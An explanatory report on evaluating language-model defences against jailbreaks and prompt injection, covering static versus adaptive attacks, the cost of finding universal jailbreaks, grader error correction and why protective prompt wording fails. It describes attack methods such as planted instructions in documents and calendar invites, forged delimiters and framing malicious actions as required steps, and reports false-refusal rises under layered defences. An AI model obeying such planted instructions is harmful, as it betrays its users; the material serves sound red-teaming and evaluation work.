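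| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. HarmBench's requests are not wrapped in jailbreaks, so the static figures here are close to a baseline, and the rises would probably have been smaller if measured from a good set of static jailbreaks.

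Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that static tests overstate what the defences provide. This is clearly true of the risk that remains, since attacks on Qwen with the layered defence succeeded 9.7% of the time in the static test and 45% in the adaptive one. It is less clear for the protection that the defence adds. The layered defence lowered Qwen's attack success rate by 24 percentage points in the static test and 29 in the adaptive one, but the relative reduction fell from 71% to 39%. On both models, the success rate rose most between the static and adaptive tests when there was no defence, so a large gap between the two tests is not in itself a sign of a bad defence.

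The choice of attacker also affected which defence looked better. On Llama, spotlighting did one point better than the self-reminder in the static test and 15 points worse in the adaptive one. The one-point difference was well within chance, so it would be fairer to say that the static test could not separate the two defences than to say, as Bayoumi and colleagues do, that it ranked them in the wrong order. Either way, a developer relying on the static test could easily have picked the defence that was twice as easy to beat.

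The layered defence raised false refusals on harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The protective wording caused most of these refusals. Most of the layered defence's advantage over spotlighting came from having the model reread its answer. This check works only as well as the model can recognise its own harmful output, which may explain why the defence worked so much better on Llama.

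An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static one and can learn from earlier ones. To separate these two advantages, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 requests to Qwen while hiding the replies, so that the attacker learned only that it had failed. Most of the gain came from the extra attempts. With no defence, the attacker succeeded on 70 requests when the replies were hidden and 72 when it could read them. With the layered defence, the figures were 41 and 48.

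Jain and colleagues ran a similar check and got a very different result. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal a secret, approve something it should reject, or do something else forbidden. On three of these, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the model's replies, and none of 36 when it could see neither. It had 15 attempts per contest in both cases.

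The two results may be compatible. The attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' check could not read the replies but could look back at its own recent prompts. The attacker in the other check had no memory, so it may have kept trying the same few ideas. If so, knowing what has already failed helps an attacker more than knowing exactly how the model refused. The checks also differed in their targets, with one using a small model with added instructions and the other using much stronger commercial models. Both checks are small, and neither settles how much an attacker gains from reading a leading model's replies.

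Across all 21 scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that the first attempt succeeded against the three models between 0% and 1% of the time. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Their conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, where they stopped to save compute.

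Each of those attempts began a new conversation. In a further test on three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests when the defending model started afresh each time and 31% when it remembered the earlier attempts. A model that has just rejected a forged instruction may be more likely to reject the next one. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that attacks spread over a conversation did much better than single messages, but the longer attacks also gave the attacker more chances. To find out whether long conversations are dangerous in themselves, a tester should compare ten messages in one conversation with ten single-message conversations.

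Trying new attacks can matter as much as repeating old ones. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute worked with its British counterpart to develop new prompt injections for an AgentDojo agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The model is old, but anyone who relies on a benchmark's original attacks can still underestimate an agent's vulnerability.

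### Calculating the effect of more attempts

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that an attempt fails is 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

Success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. To keep that chance below 5%, the defense must hold the attack's success rate to about 0.05% per attempt, or one in 2,000. A test of a few hundred attempts can't establish a rate that low.

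Real results often depart from the formula. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported how often prompt injections from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The first row below gives those figures, and the second gives what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
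|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Formula, with all scenarios equally hard | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Formula, with 37% of scenarios impossible | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100. This is probably because 4.7% is an average over some scenarios that are easy to break and some that are very hard. The easy ones are broken within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where success is rarer.

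The third row illustrates this with an invented case in which attacks can never succeed in 37% of the scenarios and succeed about 7.5% of the time in each of the others. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the later figures closely match the reported ones. This doesn't prove that 37% of the real scenarios are safe, because attacks on them might succeed after 1,000 attempts, and a test that stops at 100 wouldn't show this.

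Success rates in other tests also fell short of the formula. On undefended Qwen, the first attempt by Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker had a success rate within seven points of the 34% static rate, so at least 27%. Even at 27%, ten independent attempts would have succeeded on about 96% of requests, but the attacker succeeded on 74%. When the US institute repeated a set of attacks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts practically 100%.

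An attacker that learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, 3 of 945 first attempts succeeded, or 0.3%. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 5% of contests, but the attacker succeeded in 11%. Three successes are too few to estimate the first-attempt rate precisely, so chance could explain the difference. But the attacker without memory did so much worse that learning is a reasonable explanation.

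For these reasons, the formula can't reliably turn a published rate for one attempt into a rate for 100, but it is useful as a reference. A measured curve well below the formula's suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, and one above it suggests that the attacker is improving. The results for individual scenarios then show which ones are weak. In Jain and colleagues' main test, no attacker succeeded on six of the 21 scenarios under the main scoring rule, while attackers succeeded in 30 of 45 contests on a scenario that asked the model to draft replies to support tickets.

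The right number of attempts depends on how the system will be used. A member of the public can send a free chatbot hundreds of messages. Someone who plants an instruction on a popular web page may write it only once, but every agent that reads the page gives it another chance to work. An outsider emailing a company's billing agent may get only a few tries before a person notices. If the tester can't predict how many attempts an attacker will get, publishing the whole curve of score against number of attempts lets readers choose the point that fits their case.

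### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

Attempts are hard to compare across attackers because one may be a line of text and another an hour's work, so some testers measure time or money. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the institute's researchers had broken every system they tried, though the effort varied widely. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The success rate would have stayed at 100% throughout and would not have shown this progress.

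In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard based on how much money it takes to find a *universal jailbreak*, meaning an attack that can be reused on many different requests. Timm and colleagues, who carried out the tests, count an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. This cost is a sensible measure because an attacker could use a universal jailbreak repeatedly or pass it on to others.

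Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested them in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full 72.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
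| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random attacks | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of finding a first one, biology excluded | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent testing random attacks on Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks they yielded. The last row estimates the cost of finding just one, which is all an attacker needs. Timm and colleagues imagined someone who tests attacks in random order, drops the unpromising ones after eight requests, checks the others on about 100, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. They also adjusted for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks.

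The $14,200 is a lower bound, derived by the same reasoning as the formula for repeated attempts. If 0.3% of all possible attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 95% of the time. None appeared for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true share is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker should expect to test more than 300 attacks before finding one. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost at least $14,200. The actual cost could be far higher, or the set may contain no universal jailbreak.

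*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, compares $58 with more than $14,000 and describes the spread as over a hundredfold. However, the first figure is an average, while the second is the estimated cost of a first jailbreak. If first-jailbreak estimates are used for both, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the area. The announcement also gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, where the estimate for a first jailbreak is $206. The models rank in the same order under either method, and the order also held when Timm and colleagues varied their other assumptions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

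The bound also depends on the size of the search. Random attacks found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so all four have the same figure, over $14,200. Their protections may still differ in strength, but this search could not detect a difference.

These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the labour of building it, which would make an attack more expensive for a beginner. They also exclude attacks that adapt to the target, which Timm and colleagues postponed because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Those attacks might succeed against the two models that withstood the test. FAR.AI therefore presents the test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure. Failing it shows that a model lacks protections its competitors already use.

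The jailbreaks seem to be responsible for the failures. Timm and colleagues sent each harmful request ten times without any attack and counted a failure if any answer complied. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on one of the 360 requests and Grok 4.5 on 15. However, the researchers graded whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct, so the prices are for detailed answers that may not be working instructions.

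The leaderboard also doesn't measure false refusals. When Timm and colleagues sent the plain harmful requests to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's service blocked every one before the model could answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share blocked ranged from none in one chemical set to all in one biological set. The safeguards are meant to block such requests, but without tests on harmless chemistry or security questions, the prices can't show whether the same services also turn away legitimate users.

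## Checking the grader and the sample size

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so testers usually have a language model grade them. The grader may *miss* an unsafe answer by marking it safe, or raise a *false alarm* by marking a safe answer unsafe. Chance also adds error, because every test uses a limited number of requests and attacks. Grading errors and chance can each create a false drop in the score or hide a real one.

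### How a grader's mistakes change the drop

Let *v* be the true share of answers that are unsafe, *m* the share of unsafe answers that the grader misses, and *f* the share of safe answers on which it raises a false alarm. On average, the test will then report:

Observed unsafe rate = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × *v*

Suppose the grader mislabels 10% of safe responses and 10% of unsafe ones, both with and without the attack. If the true unsafe rate rises from 10% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 18% to 50%, so a 40-point drop in the safety score looks like a 32-point drop. A grader whose error rates stay the same makes a drop look smaller but can't create one.

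A grader whose error rates change between conditions can create an apparent drop. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems. Attacks truly succeed half the time on each, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the expected measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. The grader misses 24% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 10% and 30% for the second. If the two sets of answers came from one model before and during an attack, its score would seem to drop 14 points even though the attack had no effect. The grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both sets.

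### The MLCommons grader

Goel and colleagues published error rates for the grader used to measure the 19.8-point drop in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. They tested it on 921 items with known correct labels, after applying all their attack methods to the items. The grader missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and raised false alarms on 29.7% of safe ones. They preferred it to four other candidates partly because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

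They did not correct the benchmark scores for these errors. The correction that follows is a rough calculation from their figures, not a result of theirs. It assumes that the error rates from the 921 items also apply to the answers of the 39 tested models. The formula then becomes:

Observed unsafe rate = 0.297 + 0.532*v*

The grader marked 39.93% of the answers under attack as unsafe, which gives a true unsafe rate of about 19%. If so, about 60% of the answers it marked unsafe were false alarms.

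The observed rate before the attacks was 20.11%, which gives an impossible true rate of −18%. With these error rates, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would have an observed rate of 29.7%. The error rates therefore can't be the same in both conditions, and the most likely explanation is that the grader raised fewer false alarms on plain answers. Goel and colleagues give no error rates for plain answers, so the table uses several false alarm rates and keeps the miss rate at 17.1%.

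| False alarms on plain answers | True unsafe rate before attack | True drop, if 19.2% are unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3% | −5.0 points |
| 5% | 19.4% | −0.2 points |
| 10% | 13.9% | 5.4 points |
| 15% | 7.5% | 11.7 points |
| 20% | 0.2% | 19.1 points |

The true drop could be close to the published one, or zero. It could also be larger than any in the table, because the 29.7% may not apply to the attacked answers either. If the grader raised false alarms on 20% of those answers, the true rate under attack would be 32%.

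All 39 models scored lower under attack, so the attacks may well have worked, but an unknown part of the fall could come from the grader. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was less accurate than they would accept in version 1.0, but argue that its results were stable enough to sort models into grades. That is a reasonable defence for comparing models under the same attacks, provided the grader treats them all alike, but not for comparing plain answers with attacked ones.

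The smaller trial on images has the opposite gap, because Goel and colleagues measured its grader's errors on plain prompts but not on attacked ones. On plain prompts, the grader missed 5.5% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe ones.

### Correcting a score with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same kind of correction, with error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled:

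True unsafe rate = (observed unsafe rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

Their method also gives a margin of error that reflects both the size of the test and the number of human labels. It assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the tested ones, so a tester measuring a drop needs separate labels for plain and attacked answers. Labels from one model may also not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them assumes the grader treats both models alike.

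The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because its denominator gets small. For a grader with the MLCommons error rates, estimated from 100 safe and 100 unsafe attacked answers labelled by people, the corrected rate of 19% would have a margin of about 14 points either way. If people instead labelled 200 attacked answers chosen at random, and the tester used only those labels, the margin would be under six points.

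Lee and colleagues found something similar on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human labels alone, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. With a weak grader, it is better to estimate the drop from the human labels and use the grader to find answers worth reading.

### Why attacked answers are hard to grade

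An attack often changes the style of an answer, and a grader may react to the style instead of the content. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders label the same 900 attacked answers from a Gemma model as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 of them (19.9%) as compliance, while Llama 3.1 8B labelled none. Models refused these requests when asked plainly, so the drop in score would be about 20 points with Claude as the grader and zero with Llama.

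The grading instructions probably contributed to this. They described evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play or general education, and several attacks produced harmful answers in those forms. The smaller graders mostly labelled these answers evasive. Llama 3.1 8B still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of the answers, because most were refusals, which are easy to recognise. Counting how often a grader uses each label is easy and would have exposed the problem.

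The Llama grader's mistakes hid a drop, while the MLCommons grader's false alarms may have exaggerated one. A tester therefore can't assume that an automated grader's mistakes will make a model look worse than it is.

Recent studies disagree about how bad graders are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four graders with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did little better than guessing. But people labeled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals and kept many answers that had already fooled one grader. The result is strong evidence that a flagged answer needs checking, but it doesn't measure a grader's accuracy over a whole test.

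Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much better agreement between graders and humans on a set of 400 answers that included ordinary refusals. The best of the six graders, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human verdict 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the HarmBench grader. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, the HarmBench grader's accuracy was as low as 45% on one group of answers. JADES may have had an advantage because its developers also built the set of 400.

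A grader with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Mu's other set had 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people had judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench grader classified 85.5% of the 330 answers correctly, but 35% of those it labeled successful jailbreaks were not. A grader that labeled every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time.

False alarms build up over repeated attempts, just as successful attacks do. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, about 63% of requests will look broken after 100 tries even if the model never complies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

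### Answers that comply but are useless

Many early jailbreak studies counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this could be misleading. Earlier researchers had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

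They then had people rate 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 for how fully the jailbreak had worked. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. It even tended to rank the less effective jailbreaks above the more effective ones. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is:

Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

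"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT's scores were about 0.01 too high on average, but its typical error on a single answer was about 0.08, too high or too low.

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and checking harmful instructions takes expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about subjects such as mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost in the process:

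Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ original accuracy

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% in mathematics, even among attacks that got past refusals about equally often. An attack success rate based on refusals alone would not have shown this difference.

The tax is much smaller on stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbreak making a capable model's answers useless.

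If a model complies with a harmful request but gives useless instructions, the answer counts as a failure when the test measures whether refusals hold up, but not when it measures how much help an attacker would get. Graders can measure both by recording compliance and usefulness separately. The same rule has to apply to answers given with and without an attack, because requiring usefulness only under attack would make the drop in score look smaller.

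### Comparing attack success rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities. They examine a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The new attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request while GCG had one, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

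Extra attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with its answers set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one answer as a success. In an earlier study that used the same requests and model, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88% with about 50 tries. The two tests used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from the extra tries.

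Some of the 160 requests were not harmful either. One was about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about politics. If a test counts harmless answers like these as failures, the baseline score is too low and the attack has less room to reduce it.

Someone comparing two published drops in score should check that the tests used similar requests, the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

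### How much could be chance

Even a perfect grader leaves some uncertainty, because a different set of requests would give a somewhat different score. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate about 95% of the time. For *x* unsafe answers out of *n*, a simple method that works reasonably well for small samples adds two unsafe and two safe answers before calculating the range:

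*p* = (*x* + 2) ÷ (*n* + 4)

Interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* + 4))

If a model gives 40 unsafe answers to 100 attacked requests, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe answers runs from about 31% to 50%. Another model that gives 45 unsafe answers might be no worse.

When a test finds no failures, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate, about 3 ÷ *n* for *n* trials. It comes from the formula for repeated attempts, by setting the chance of no failures in *n* trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for the failure rate *p*. A model with no failures in 30 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 10%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the mathematics to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure.

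When failures are rare, a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Kaur considers a test of 520 requests and two possible failure rates, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. A clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. An attack that better separates risky models from acceptable ones can be far more informative than a longer list of requests. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds 90% of the time on risky models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers in the test for rare failures.

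#### Comparing the same requests

Because a drop compares two answers to the same request, its margin of error depends on how many answers changed. Let *b* be the number that went from safe to unsafe and *c* the number that went from unsafe to safe. The drop is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and an approximate 95% interval is:

Drop ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

The two invented models' scores both fell from 80% to 70%. In the first model, 25 answers became unsafe and 15 became safe, so the interval for the drop runs from −2 to 22 points, and the drop could be chance. In the second, 10 became unsafe and none became safe, so the interval runs from 4 to 16 points, which is good evidence of a real drop. If the tester had treated the plain and attacked answers as unrelated samples, both intervals would have run from −2 to 22 points.

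#### Grouping repeated runs

Running the same scenario many times produces less information than running many scenarios. Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and an attack always works on four of them and never on the rest. It succeeds in 200 of 1,000 runs, or 20%. Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But the test has found that 4 of 20 scenarios are vulnerable, and the interval for that proportion is about 8% to 42%.

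The remedy is to calculate a success rate for each scenario and treat the scenarios as the sample. The extra runs improve the estimate for each scenario, but they can't show how the model would do on scenarios the tester left out. The same applies when a tester sends many attacked versions of one request.

#### Attacks outside the sample

A confidence interval covers only the kinds of requests and attacks that the tester sampled. With 629 attacked cases, the interval around the 1.9% success rate for static attacks on Meta-SecAlign would be about 1% to 3%, far below the adaptive attack's 96%. Running ten times as many static attacks would only have narrowed the interval.

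### A procedure for checking a result

1. Have people label random samples of both plain and attacked answers, using the same requests in each sample and without seeing the grader's verdicts. With 200 answers from each condition, unsafe rates of 10% and 30% would give a drop of 20 points with a margin of about eight or less. Two people should label some of the same answers, since people disagree too. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of labellers agreed on 85% of one sample and 79% of another.

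2. Compare the grader's misses and false alarms in the two conditions. If they differ noticeably, report the drop calculated from the human labels as the main result.

3. Run a second grader from a different developer on all the answers, and read the ones on which the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

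4. Read the claimed successes, as Nasr and colleagues did for their attacks, or a random sample if there are too many. Do the same for plain answers that the grader marked unsafe. Otherwise the check will remove false alarms from the post-attack score but leave them in the baseline, making the drop look too small.

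## Why defences written into the prompt fail under attack

Suppose an office worker asks a language model to summarise a supplier's report, and someone has hidden a line in the report telling the model to reply with a code word instead. A prompt-based defence should make the model ignore the line and write the summary. This often works on attacks written without the defence in mind, but usually fails once the attacker can adjust the hidden line, because the defence and the attack are both just text that the model reads.

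### How the main methods work

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested their method, spotlighting, on a task much like this one. It marks the untrusted text, here the supplier's report, and explains the marking to the model. The simplest version, delimiting, puts a symbol before and after the report and tells the model never to obey anything in between. Datamarking inserts a marker throughout the report, for instance by replacing every space with a caret. Encoding converts the report into a code such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

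Hines and colleagues planted instructions to reply with a keyword in 1,000 documents. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed them in 50% to 60% of cases. Telling it to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so they recommended it only for stronger models.

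They advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can forge the boundary. A random marker for each request makes forgery much harder. If the marker is five characters drawn from a set of 20, a guess has a one in 3.2 million (20⁵) chance of being right.

*Prompt Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The model reads the request for a summary, then the report, then the request again, so the instruction hidden in the report no longer comes last.

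*RPO*, short for Robust Prompt Optimization, is meant for jailbreaks. In the example, this would be a user trying to make the summary tool write something its developer has forbidden. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, use a program to find a protective suffix, a string of tokens that the developer adds to the user's message. For a harmful request *x*, a jailbreak *a* and a suffix *s*, the program alternates between two steps:

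Attack step: choose *a* to maximise P(harmful answer | *x*, *a*, *s*)

Defence step: choose *s* to maximise P(refusal | *x*, *a*, *s*)

In the attack step, the program picks the most effective jailbreak from a set. In the defence step, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for tokens in the suffix, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Zhou and colleagues reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2. Their theory allows for every possible change to the prompt, but the program can only optimise the suffix against the jailbreaks in its set, and an attacker can look for others.

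### Why protective wording is not an enforced rule

Because a language model has no separate channel for instructions, it uses the developer's wording, the user's request and the supplier's report together to calculate how likely each possible next token is:

P(next token | developer's wording, user's request, report)

Because the model was trained to follow instructions, the protective wording makes it more likely to write a summary, and the hidden line makes it more likely to write the code word. No separate software checks which text has the authority to give instructions. Training a model to rank instructions by their source makes it more likely to obey the right ones, but does not guarantee that it will.

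The developer also has to choose the protective wording in advance, and the attacker can then try one hidden line after another until the model is more likely to follow the hidden line than the protective wording.

Hines and colleagues compare the shared input to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the tones to other frequencies so that speech wouldn't trigger them by accident, but people could still make free calls by imitating the tones. Phone companies solved the problem by sending control signals over a separate network. Spotlighting is more like the change of frequency, and Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to give current language models a separate channel.

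An attacker can get past marking without forging the boundary between data and instructions. One attack described by He and colleagues presents the planted instruction as urgent data that the model is supposed to pass on. The model can recognise the text as data and still act on it. Against Prompt Sandwiching, one attack found by Nasr and colleagues presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help much here, because the model treats the malicious action as part of carrying out the request.

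Spotlighting may work mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, though its name suggests a different reason. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this with their version in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect it to do worse in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

### Results under adaptive attack

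Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the team's adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People in the team's contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Those counts don't show which defence is stronger, since they depend on how many people tried and how often.

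The researchers tested RPO on harmful requests from HarmBench. Their gradient-guided attack succeeded 96% of the time and their reinforcement-learning attack 98%. The original success rates of 6% and 0% came from a different benchmark, so subtracting them would not isolate the effect of switching from static to adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them. This fits the shared-input explanation. If the wording had blocked a whole type of attack, attackers would have had to switch to another. The defences may still have made each success take longer, which the final success rates wouldn't show. But if an attacker's success rate is above 95%, the defence can be stopping no more than 5% of that attacker's attacks, even if every one would succeed against the undefended model.

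One could object that Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting with delimiters, the variant that Hines and colleagues advise against. Nasr and colleagues also describe it as marking the trusted text, whereas the original marks the untrusted text. Shi and colleagues tested something closer to datamarking, with special tokens spread through the untrusted text. In their test, a user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation containing a planted instruction to leak the user's passport number. The table gives the range of success rates for three attack programs.

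| Defence | Attacks developed without the defence | Attacks developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97–100% | Not applicable |
| Explanation and examples of attacks, before the invitation | 34–68% | 60–98% |
| Spotlighting | 13–75% | 65–82% |
| Warning, after the invitation | 0–6% | 0–11% |

Spotlighting therefore still helped against adaptive attacks, but far less than the static results suggested. The warning did much better. The attacker wanted the model to reveal private information, and the warning, which came last in the input, told it not to. On Gemini 2.5, adding the warning lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 94.6% to 6.2%.

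This is the best evidence here that a prompt-based defence can withstand an adaptive attacker. But the attacker had only one kind of goal, a single forbidden action in a single step, and Shi and colleagues think the warning probably overfits that setting. A warning about private information might not stop an attack that deletes files.

### Where protective wording helps

Other adaptive tests have found smaller but useful benefits. He and colleagues ran six adaptive attacks on two small models. Prompt Sandwiching roughly halved the attack success rate, from 32.1% to 16.3% on Qwen and from 14.2% to 7.1% on Llama, and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by only one or two percentage points. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate by less than four points on each model and ordinary task performance by about four. These figures are averages over strong and weak attacks on 40 cases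 per model, whereas Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best. The models and attack budgets also differed, so the 16.3% and the 95% don't contradict each other.

Protective wording can also make an attack take longer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. With no defence, the attacker got everything within nine rounds. It needed 49 rounds to get nearly everything when security rules were added, 84 with delimiters, and 277 with security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the order could be partly luck. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security testing, though the delay they found counts in the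 defences' favour.

After 25 rounds, the prompt with rules at its start and end had leaked only a fragment of its instructions. A tester who stopped there would have thought it nearly secure. It might have been secure enough against an attacker who gets only 20 tries before someone closes the account.

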